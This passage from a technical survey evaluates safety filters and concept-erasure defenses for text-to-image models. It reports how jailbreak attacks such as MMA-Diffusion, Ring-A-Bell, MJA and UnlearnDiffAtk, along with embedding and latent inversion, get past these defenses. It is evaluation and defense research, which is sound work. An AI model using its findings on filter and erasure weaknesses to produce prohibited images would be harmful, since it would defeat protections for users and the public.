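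The classifier test did not predict the results for attacks that use a language model to reword requests, because its only adversarial prompts came from MMA-Diffusion. It did predict the result for MMA-Diffusion itself. GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of the original versions of those prompts in the test, and only 4.75% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts got through the running system.

Most of the DACA prompts that passed the filter produced harmless images, so blocking them would have prevented little harm. The most useful figure would be GPT-4o-mini's recall on prompts that would produce a harmful image. It can't be calculated from the published results, because nobody generated images from the blocked prompts.

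Zhang and colleagues, in their *T2I-RiskyPrompt* benchmark, tested filters inside a running system both with and without an attack. They attached each filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a prompt as a success if either of two images was harmful and got out. These are the rates for unaltered prompts, with the average over all 14 kinds of content and four of the kinds separately:

| Filter | Average | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Bloody content | Logos |
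|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.676 | 0.737 |
| Keyword list | 0.119 | 0.021 | 0.222 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Text classifier | 0.170 | 0.013 | 0.110 | 0.261 | 0.627 |
| CLIP-NSFW (image) | 0.662 | 0.172 | 0.816 | 0.670 | 0.737 |
| Q16 (image) | 0.510 | 0.834 | 0.365 | 0.180 | 0.720 |
| All four combined | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.023 |

The best single filter is the keyword list, although keyword lists did badly in JailbreakDiffBench. Zhang and colleagues built their own list because existing ones missed many of the risks in their dataset. Matching was also easier because the dataset's rewritten prompts state the harm outright. The 0.119 is therefore the result for a list whose authors knew the test prompts, and a list written in advance for unknown users would almost certainly do worse.

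The paper concludes that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images. The test is weak evidence for this, even apart from the custom list. CLIP-NSFW detects sexual content, so it could not have caught logos. The two-image rule also favors prompt filters, because blocking a prompt stops both images, while an image filter has to catch each one. If both images are harmful and an image filter independently catches 80% of such images, at least one gets through 36% of the time. A prompt filter with the same recall would let only 20% of the prompts through. In JailbreakDiffBench, by contrast, the best image filter had higher recall and a much lower false-positive rate than GPT-4o-mini had on prompts.

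Zhang and colleagues then ran five attacks and plotted the results. The keyword list lost much of its advantage because MMA-Diffusion had high success rates against it in several categories. MMA-Diffusion did worst against the text classifier, which still detected the meaning of its prompts. The attacks based on language models, especially MJA, had high success rates against that classifier. All the attacks did better against the image filters. Combining the four filters helped, but some attacks still got through.

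The keyword list had the lowest rate of harmful images without an attack, but one attack bypassed it easily. Ranking filters by recall on unaltered requests can't reveal that weakness.

This test also included no harmless prompts. Adding a filter can only lower the rate of harmful images, so the combination was bound to score best, but each filter also blocks some harmless requests. In JailbreakDiffBench, NSFW-Text-Classifier wrongly blocked 14.6% of prompts and Q16 wrongly blocked 6.4% of images. If these errors were independent, a system using both would block 20% of harmless requests.

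### The effect of the threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold makes it block more of everything, so it reduces the ASR and raises the false-positive rate. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured how strongly the threshold affects the ASR. They ran FLUX.2 on their own servers with OpenAI's moderation tool as a filter. The tool gives a score for sexual content, and the team compared a lenient threshold of 0.85 with a strict one of 0.05. The success rates are shares of images, with Gemini as the judge:

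| Attack, trained at the lenient threshold | Lenient (0.85) | Strict (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, with Gemini as its reward | 13.0% | 0% |
| FGPI, with Gemini as its reward | 8.3% | 0% |
| FGPI, with its usual kind of reward | 2.9% | 0% |

The image model and the trained attack were the same in both columns, and one filter setting accounts for the whole difference between them. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that FLUX.2 was safe or that Curiosity was useless.

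Some of the drop might come from training the attacks against the lenient filter. Training them against the strict filter didn't help, because too few attempts succeeded to learn from. Collecting training data for FGPI produced 51 harmful images from 1,444 attempts at the lenient threshold (3.5%) and 3 from 1,550 at the strict one (0.2%).

RISE, the team's own stronger attack, still got past the strict filter (threshold 0.05) on 4.75% of prompts, averaged over three runs. That rate counts a prompt as a success if any of its three images is harmful, so it isn't directly comparable with the table, but it implies that at least 1.6% of the images were harmful. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to Curiosity and FGPI.

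The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for either threshold. The defense would be worth using if the strict setting blocked 1% of ordinary requests, but useless for most products if it blocked 30%.

### Reporting success at a fixed false-positive rate

A fairer comparison would set every filter to block the same share of harmless requests before measuring the ASR. Take $m$ harmless prompts $h_1, \dots, h_m$. At threshold $\tau$, the filter's false-positive rate is

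$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[s(h_j) \ge \tau]$$

The tester picks an acceptable rate $\alpha$, such as 1%, and finds the strictest threshold that respects it:

$$\tau_\alpha = \min\{\tau : F(\tau) \le \alpha\}$$

The result to report is the ASR at $\tau_\alpha$. If the system has several filters, $F$ should be the share of harmless requests that at least one of them blocks.

In JailbreakDiffBench, NSFW-Text-Classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.93. NSFW-Text-Classifier's recall is about twice as high (83.5% versus 43.8%), mainly because the threshold for OpenAI's tool is set to allow fewer false positives. Lowering that threshold would catch many more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones.

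The AUROC can't replace the comparison at a fixed false-positive rate. It averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that block half of all harmless prompts, which would be unacceptable in most products. Two filters with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

When a language-model guard gives a one-word verdict, a tester has no threshold to adjust. The AUROCs of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the benchmark are exactly what yes-or-no answers would produce. A tester could ask the model for a score instead of a verdict, or vary the policy. Adding examples to the policy lowered GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate from 13.8% to 6.7%, but also lowered its recall from 84.0% to 76.6%.

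The harmless set also has to be large. With 1,000 prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one flagged prompt. Even with 10,000, the 0.14% measured for OpenAI's tool has a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.23%. The acceptable rate also varies by service, since one for children can accept more false positives than one for professional illustrators. Reporting the ASR at two or three false-positive rates would cover most uses.

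### The cost of over-blocking

A false-positive rate that looks small in a benchmark can dominate in real use, because most requests are harmless. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the filter has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful. At its rates in JailbreakDiffBench, GPT-4o-mini would block 84 of the 100 harmful prompts and about 1,360 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, would be only about 6%. On the benchmark itself, where 36.5% of prompts are harmful, the same rates give a precision of 78%.

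The other filters compare as follows on the same 10,000 prompts:

| Filter | Harmful prompts blocked (of 100) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 44 | 14 | 76% |
| DistilBERT checker | 63 | 220 | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 77 | 661 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 1,362 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 5,426 | 2% |

Each step down the table catches a few more harmful prompts but blocks increasingly many harmless ones. Removing the examples from GPT-4o-mini's policy would block about 7 more harmful prompts and 700 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. A developer might accept it to prevent sexual images of children but not to prevent images of cartoon characters.

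This trade-off also appears in a commercial product. OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4o's image generator on thousands of conversations from people it had hired to attack the system. With only the prompt and image filters, the system produced unsafe output 4.5% of the time and refused acceptable requests 5.9% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe output fell by about a third, to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals more than doubled, to 14.4%. These conversations were unusually difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

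### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A filter's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts the test includes. A filter that never blocks a picture of a mountain may still block a medical illustration or a scene from a video game.

*OVERT* collects 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky, along with a set of harmful ones. A language model wrote candidate prompts, and *OVERT* kept those that Chameleon-7B often refused, so refusal rates on the set are much higher than they would be for ordinary requests. DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of the harmless prompts involving individuals' privacy when tested through OpenAI's API and 88% when tested through ChatGPT. The image model had the same name in both cases, so most of the difference probably came from the software around it.

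In *OVERT*, systems that gave more safe responses to harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and types of content. Part of this correlation follows from the scoring, which counts every refusal of a harmful prompt as a safe response. Even a system that refused prompts at random would score higher on both measures if it refused more often.

*InGuard* has more recent results on five open models. A group at Alibaba built its test set of 10,000 prompts from real images, and included harmless prompts that are close to harmful ones, such as requests for a character who resembles a protected one but is someone else. Two conventional text classifiers, mE5 and mBERT, wrongly flagged 8.0% and 13.1% of the harmless prompts. InGuard's own classifier, which reads the embeddings from the image model's text encoder, wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6%, depending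 on the model.

In those rates, a prompt counts as harmless if its text is harmless. If it instead counts as harmless whenever the unfiltered model draws a safe picture, mE5's false-positive rate rises to between 35% and 47%, and InGuard's classifier does about as badly. Most of the extra false alarms are risky prompts for which the model drew safe pictures. A user who wanted something prohibited loses little when these prompts are blocked, but the same filter can look good or bad depending on which definition a benchmark uses.

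The group also compared complete systems. The conventional one combined mE5 with an image classifier. InGuard combined its prompt classifier with the check during denoising, and it altered the embeddings of some risky prompts to get a safe picture instead of refusing. "Harmless requests affected" covers requests whose prompt and unfiltered image were both safe, but which the system blocked or, in InGuard's case, changed noticeably:

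| Model | Safe outcomes, no filter | Safe outcomes, conventional | Safe outcomes, InGuard | Harmless requests affected, conventional | Harmless requests affected, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
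| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

On this test, conventional filters could stop nearly all the harmful images, but only by blocking about one harmless request in ten. InGuard was similarly safe and blocked about a third as many harmless requests. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from InGuard's design, because the researchers chose its blocking thresholds separately for each model and didn't match them to those of the conventional system. A conventional filter with a better threshold might close some of the gap. The prompts were also ordinary requests, so InGuard's 98% safety rate was measured without any attack. The paper leaves robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work, and the ASR when InGuard blocks the same 3% to 5% of harmless requests remains unmeasured.

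## Testing concept erasure and other changes to the model

Alignment-based defenses never refuse a request, so a tester can judge them only by the images the model produces. That includes images of harmless things, such as chairs, because an edit that suppresses nudity can also make those images worse.

### How the methods change the model

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers the denoising and leaves the weights alone. It extends classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt. At each pass, the denoiser predicts the noise in the latent $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt $p$ and once without it. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the sampler exaggerates that pull by a factor $s$:

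$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

SLD adds a prediction for a text $S$ that describes unsafe content, and subtracts the pull of that text:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\epsilon(z_t, p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t, S) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Schramowski and colleagues designed the weight $\mu$ to act only on the parts of the latent where the prompt already pulls toward the unsafe concept, so a picture of a mountain should come out almost unchanged.

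ESD, which *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced, builds a similar subtraction into the weights. It starts with two copies of the model, a frozen one with weights $\theta^*$ and one to train with weights $\theta$. Both receive a noisy latent and the name of the concept $c$, such as "nudity". Training then minimizes this loss, in the form that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)]\big) \right\|^2$$

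Suppose the frozen model predicts $u$ without the concept and $u + d$ with it. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $u - d$, so the trained copy learns to respond to "nudity" by moving away from it as far as the original would have moved toward it. ESD needs only the concept's name, not training pictures. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits concepts tied to a name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *CRCE* (2025) criticizes ESD for targeting one concept without considering the effect on others, which nothing in the loss protects.

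UCE and MACE edit cross-attention, where the words meet the picture. Each of these layers multiplies the prompt's embedding by two matrices to get keys and values. The keys determine which part of the picture responds to which word, and the values determine what the word contributes there. UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), replaces each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimizes

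$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W^{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The first sum makes each erased concept $c_i$ act like a substitute $c_i^*$, which for nudity can be empty text. The second sum protects a list $P$ of other concepts, and the last term keeps the matrix close to the original everywhere else. Because every term is a square, a single formula gives the edited matrix without training. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, but MACE doesn't apply to autoregressive image generators.

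*MACE* (2024) combines an edit of this kind with training. For each concept, it trains a LoRA module, a small add-on to the weights, using pictures of the concept and masks that show where it appears. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), the module is trained to reduce the concept's activation in the masked part of the attention map. Another closed-form step then merges the modules, and the method can handle up to 100 concepts at once.

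SafeGen changes the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other and don't take the prompt as input. Its training data pairs harmful pictures with mosaic versions of them, so the model learns to produce the mosaic. In principle, the defense should work however the user words the request.

SafetyDPO uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred over the other. Here each pair contains a safe picture, which is preferred, and a harmful one. Training rewards the model for denoising the safe picture better than a frozen copy of itself does, and the harmful picture worse. Like MACE, SafetyDPO trains several specialized modules and merges them.

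Two other methods, Receler and AdvUnlearn, start from ESD and add adversarial training. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), Receler does this by learning adversarial prompts during erasure, and AdvUnlearn resists attacks best when it edits the text encoder.

### What the success rate measures when nothing is blocked

For these defenses, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that produce an image the judge labels harmful. A low ASR can mean that the edit suppressed the concept, but it can also mean that the attack garbled the request, that the original model could rarely draw the concept, or that the edit damaged the model's ability to generate images in general. To tell these apart, a tester has to run the adversarial prompts on the original model, the unaltered prompts on the edited model, and harmless prompts on both.

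Some studies report the reduction from the original model instead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested 13 methods this way. (They are not the group that measured NudeNet's errors in *Mind the Trojan Horse*.) If the original model produces $N_0$ unsafe images and the edited one produces $N$, the erasure proportion is

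$$\text{EP} = \frac{N_0 - N}{N_0}$$

An erasure proportion of 60% leaves an ASR of 38% if the original model's rate was 95%, but only 8% if it was 20%. The proportion is negative when the edited model produces more unsafe images than the original, as ESD-u did on prompts from the forum 4chan (−1.2%).

### Success before and after an attack

*To Generate or Not?* splits the ASR into two parts. The pre-attack rate (pre-ASR) is the no-attack baseline, and the post-attack rate (post-ASR) is the share of prompts that succeed only after the attack has changed them:

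$$\text{ASR} = \text{pre-ASR} + \text{post-ASR}$$

The attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, requires the edited model's weights. One of its tests used 50 prompts for parachutes on models that ESD and Forget-Me-Not (FMN) had edited to remove them:

| | ESD | FMN |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed unaltered (pre-ASR) | 2 prompts (4%) | 23 prompts (46%) |
| Succeed only after the attack (post-ASR) | 25 prompts (50%) | 27 prompts (54%) |
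| Total (ASR) | 27 prompts (54%) | 50 prompts (100%) |
| Share of the initially failing prompts that the attack unlocked | 25 of 48 (52%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |

The attack succeeded on every prompt that FMN had stopped but only about half of those that ESD had stopped, even though their post-ASRs suggest the two methods are about equally robust. The post-ASR can't exceed one minus the pre-ASR, so a defense that fails on most unaltered prompts leaves few for the attack to add. The paper mistakenly describes a high pre-ASR as a sign of robustness, when it means the defense often fails without any attack.

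The split also depends on what counts as the concept coming back. Van Gogh's style was detected by a classifier that distinguishes 129 styles. The earlier figures for ESD, a rise from 2% to 32%, count only images for which Van Gogh was the classifier's top prediction. When Van Gogh only had to be among the top three, the rate rose from 16% to 76%.

UnlearnDiffAtk's evaluation also kept each prompt's original random seed, which fixes the starting noise. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how often a prompt that fails with one seed succeeds with another, without any attack. They ran 200 unaltered nudity prompts through edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, first with one fixed seed and then with 20 others:

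| Method | Nude images, one seed | Nude images, 20 seeds | Nude images on new seeds, for prompts that had seemed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| FMN | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Testing with one seed gives nearly the same average rate as testing with 20 for every method except FMN, so the "safety illusion" that Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute to single-seed tests is mostly absent from the averages. A single seed is misleading about individual prompts. With MACE, prompts that had passed the single-seed test produced nudity in 22% of new images, and the totals imply a rate of about 51% for prompts that had failed. A prompt that fails once is therefore more likely to fail again, but a large part of any single result is chance.

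Some of the prompts in a post-ASR might therefore have succeeded unaltered on a different seed.

As a remedy, Komaei Koma and colleagues propose concentrating the fine-tuning on starting noise that still produces the concept. With ESD, this cut the number of nude images from 510 to 201 out of 4,000. NudeNet guided the training, but a different classifier scored the results and people checked 2,000 images per method, so the improvement is unlikely to come from exploiting flaws in the scoring classifier.

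### Nine defenses on several kinds of harm

Zhang and colleagues tested nine alignment-based defenses on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts from their T2I-RiskyPrompt set. As in their test of filters, one harmful image out of two counted as a success. The table gives success rates for each kind of content, with two measures of image quality that the next part explains:

| Defense | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | Copyright | Political | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
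|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 91.4% | – | 30.97 |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 15.82 | 29.83 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 54.5% | 67.1% | 17.58 | 29.99 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 54.5% | 23.9% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
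| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | – | – | 23.05 | 28.35 |
| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 85.4% | 20.1% | 21.81 | 29.75 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | – | – | 15.82 | 30.00 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.5% | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

(A negative prompt gives the sampler a text to steer away from. RECE and SPEED edit the weights directly, as UCE does, and TRCE fine-tunes both the text and the image side of the model.)

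These results are for unaltered requests, so they are pre-attack rates as defined above and don't show how well the defenses resist jailbreaks.

Each row also combines results from up to three models. Zhang and colleagues made one version of each defense for the first four kinds of content together, another for copyright and a third for politics. The quality scores are for the first version. The dashes for RECE and SafetyDPO mean that training collapsed and left an unusable model. The copyright column probably covers only cartoon characters, not logos, because the undefended model's 82.6% equals its rate for cartoon characters elsewhere in the paper.

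No defense is best in every category. SLD cut the success rate for violence from 74.2% to 17.9% but hardly changed it for pornography. SPEED did well on political figures, but its success rate for copyright was slightly higher than with no defense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that copyrighted images are hard to suppress because they vary so much, between characters and between pictures of the same character. TRCE did best on pornography and copyright, and MACE did best on the other four categories. A developer who looked only at success rates would probably choose MACE, but it has by far the worst quality scores in the table.

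### Low success rates from damaged models

An edit that made a model return gray static for every prompt would reduce its ASR to zero against any attack. To detect such damage, testers give the edited model harmless captions, often from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions.

The FID then compares these pictures as a group with a reference set, and a higher value usually means lower quality. The CLIP score is the average similarity between each picture and its caption, usually multiplied by 100. It measures prompt fidelity, so it falls when the pictures don't match what the user asked for. A model can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If it generated an attractive landscape for every caption, each picture would look fine, but few would match their captions.

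MACE has very different scores in three studies, all of which used Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Study | What MACE had to erase | Effect on harmful images | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komaei Koma and colleagues | Nudity | 31% of images, down from 85% | 18.8 (original model: 17.8) | 24.4 (original model: 24.7) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pornography, violence, disturbing and illegal content | 1% to 19% of prompts, down from 74% to 98% | 36.5 (TRCE: 12.1) | 25.1 (original model: 31.0) |
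| Chen and colleagues | Nudity, violence and horror | 34% fewer than the original model | 51.2 (ESD-u: 17.8) | 16.4 (ESD-u: 24.7) |

FIDs can be compared within each row but not between rows, because the studies used different captions and reference images. MACE did little damage when it erased only nudity and a lot when it erased several kinds of content. The number of targets is probably the main reason, though the training settings may differ too.

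The version with good image quality still produced nudity in 31% of images, and the version with very low jailbreak success rates produced poor images of harmless scenes. Citing the low success rates from one study alongside the good image quality from another would wrongly suggest that a single version had both.

It is unknown how much of MACE's low success rate in Zhang and colleagues' test comes from damage. Their judge checks whether a picture contains specific risky elements that people listed for each prompt, so it counts a picture too muddled to show them as safe. Strong suppression doesn't have to do this much damage, since TRCE had a lower success rate than MACE on pornography and a CLIP score within half a point of the original model's.

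Chen and colleagues found MACE much more effective against adversarial prompts than against ordinary ones. It prevented 85% of the unsafe images that Ring-A-Bell's prompts would otherwise have produced, behind only AdvUnlearn (94%) and SLD at its strongest setting (96%). They attribute this to MACE's training on unsafe pictures, which makes it less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. General damage to the model could also contribute, but the FID of 51.2 may not apply to the versions that resisted the attack, because the attack test used a separate version for each kind of content.

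Several of these defenses have a strength setting that works much like a filter's threshold. Chen and colleagues tested three settings of SLD:

| SLD setting | Unsafe images removed, ordinary prompts | Nude images removed, Ring-A-Bell prompts | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 58.4% | 3.0% | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Strong | 80.2% | 51.5% | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| Max | 91.8% | 93.9% | 33.4 | 23.8 |

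SLD is either almost useless against Ring-A-Bell or one of the best defenses in the study, depending on its setting. Its success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the setting and a quality score. The fairest comparison would resemble comparing filters at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester would set each defense to the greatest strength that keeps the CLIP score on harmless captions within, say, half a point of the original model's, and then measure the ASR.

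*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) runs 1,000 Ring-A-Bell prompts per concept and reports attack success rates alongside image quality, prompt fidelity and the effect on other concepts. It doesn't first match the methods on image quality, so readers still have to weigh a lower success rate against worse images.

### Related and composed concepts

Scores on everyday captions can miss damage to concepts close to the erased one, because few of the captions mention anything related to it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark for finding this damage. It combines 79 kinds of object, such as cars and couches, with sizes, colors and materials to make 5,056 prompts like "a small red metallic car". The paper tests six erasure methods, with four images generated per prompt.

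If the erased concept is "car", a red car should disappear too, while a red bus should remain. These are the shares of prompts for which the object still appeared, with CLIP as the judge:

| Method | Erased objects and their variants (should be low) | Everything else (should be high) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% |
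| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% |

MACE reduced the appearance of erased objects by 64 percentage points, but it also reduced the appearance of everything else by 37 points. So more than half of what looks like erasure also happened to objects that MACE was supposed to leave alone. Three other judges gave results within a few points of these, which makes a judging error an unlikely explanation. (Everyday objects are much easier to judge than nudity or violence.)

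Erasure methods suppress the exact target and its closest variants well, but the object reappears more often as the description moves further from the erased phrase. In one example, models that could no longer draw "a bird" still drew a red bird. Erasure damages harmless concepts most when they are close to the target. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

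Erasing a broad category had little effect on its members. After "vehicle" was erased, between 92% and 95% of the pictures from prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still showed a vehicle, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the 11 categories, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. Testing only with the word "vehicle" would have made the erasure look successful. The same could happen with a broad target such as "violence", but SEE contains only ordinary objects, so it can't be used to measure how often this happens.

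Saha and colleagues found two more effects:

- **Attributes move to other objects.** When a prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant after the erasure of "couch", the plant could turn blue. In the original model, the attribute appeared on the wrong object in 35% of cases. After erasure, this rose to between 52% and 61%.
- **The order of erasure matters.** Erasing the variants of a concept one after another suppressed it better than erasing them all at once. With all 63 variants of "couch" erased together, the models still drew couches.

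For nudity, the nearby harmless concept is a clothed person. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced exposed genitals, breasts and buttocks with how much it reduced other exposed body parts, such as feet and bellies. SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights most sensitive to unsafe images, did worst of the 13 methods. Its reduction was 6.4 percentage points larger for the other parts than for the sexual ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model associated the whole human body with nudity.

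SalUn also had the lowest nudity rate of the methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested without their own remedy, at about 2%. But on harmless versions of the nudity prompts, with "a nude person" changed to "a person", it had the lowest CLIP score of all the methods, at 20.0 compared with 24.7 for the original model. Part of SalUn's low nudity rate probably comes from drawing people badly or not at all.

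### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

An erased concept can also come back through inputs other than ordinary text. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three kinds of input:

- **Text prompts**, both ordinary ones and adversarial ones from Ring-A-Bell.
- **Learned embeddings.** Personalization tools can fit a new embedding to a reference picture, so that a made-up word stands for whatever the picture shows.
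- **Inverted latents.** Image editors can run the denoising process backward from an existing picture to find starting noise that leads back to it.

For embeddings and latents, there is a white-box version that uses the erased model's own weights and a black-box version that does the preparation on the original model. Together with text prompts, this makes five scenarios. The erased concepts were ten harmless ones, such as airplanes and cats, and a detector checked whether they reappeared:

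| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent with an empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent with an empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

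The original model drew the concept for 96.1% of the ordinary prompts. Weng and colleagues summarize the white-box results as over 90%, which is true of every erasure method with inverted latents but only of ESD and UCE with learned embeddings. Receler's adversarial training seems to help against learned embeddings, and it also kept Ring-A-Bell from having any effect. Adding slight noise to the reference pictures raised the black-box embeddings' success rate against ESD to 74.0% and against UCE to 54.2%, but hardly changed it against Receler.

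Someone using a hosted service that accepts only text could attempt only the text scenario. The two white-box scenarios require the erased model's weights. The black-box ones don't, but they require feeding an embedding or a latent into the erased model, which a text box doesn't allow. A service that let users upload their own embeddings could also be attacked through the black-box embedding scenario. For the developer of a text-only service, the most relevant figures are therefore the 14.8% to 66.7% for adversarial text, not the 90%.

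The latent results are also weaker evidence about erasure than their size suggests. The starting noise encodes a picture of an airplane, so with an empty prompt the model only has to reconstruct one the attacker already had. A model that had never learned about airplanes might be able to do this too, but Weng and colleagues didn't test one. An embedding contains much less information than a picture, so a model given an embedding has to supply more of the airplane itself.

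In the white-box version of the latent test, the erased concept reappeared more often with an empty prompt (over 92%) than with a prompt that named it (the lowest rates were just above 50%). This suggests that much of the erasure is a response to the concept's name, such as "airplane".

### Removal or suppression

Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure mostly disrupts the link between words and pictures but leaves the concept itself in the model. This matters most for downloadable models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them. Weng and colleagues cite an earlier finding by George and colleagues that fine-tuning on a few samples can revive erased concepts.

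The design of the methods makes suppression plausible. UCE changes only the matrices that process the text, so the layers used to draw a body are unchanged. ESD-u changes other layers, but its loss trains the model to respond differently only when the concept's name is in the prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues' results also suggest suppression for several methods, since the same edited model and prompt can produce nudity with some starting noise and not with other noise.

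Still, recovering a concept through fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model retained it after erasure, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new concepts, perhaps from only a few pictures. What's missing is a comparison with a model that was never trained on the concept. If the erased model relearns the concept much faster than that model learns it, some knowledge must have remained.

*UNO* (2025) ran this comparison on small image generators. It retrained a model from scratch without the data to be forgotten, gave the retrained and the unlearned models the same 50 training updates on that data, and measured how often each then produced the forgotten class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, all the unlearned models produced the class less often than the retrained model did, so they were harder to teach than a model that had never seen the data. On CelebA, which contains celebrity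 faces, every unlearned model produced it more often than the retrained model did, so these models had kept something of the data they seemed to have forgotten.

Each of those results comes from one run with 128 generated images, so small differences could be noise. The experiment also left out ImageNet, a much larger collection, because training a model from scratch on it would have cost too much. Retraining Stable Diffusion from scratch would also be too expensive. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which Stability AI trained on filtered data, could serve as a rough substitute for a model trained without nudity, but the filter missed some unsafe images, and the model differs from version 1.4 in other ways, including its text encoder.

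## Comparing the types of defense under the same attacks

A developer choosing between a filter and concept erasure needs results for both under the same attacks, but most papers test only one type of defense. Two studies each tested both types against a single set of attacks. Their results differ on which type resists attacks better and on how well several of the attacks work.

### Four kinds of content

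Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the paper that introduced MJA. Six of them have come up before, and the seventh, SGT, uses a language model to reword requests. The 400 requests were split evenly between sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content. NudeNet judged the sexual images and Q16 judged the rest. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four kinds of content. The last two columns are calculated from the others:

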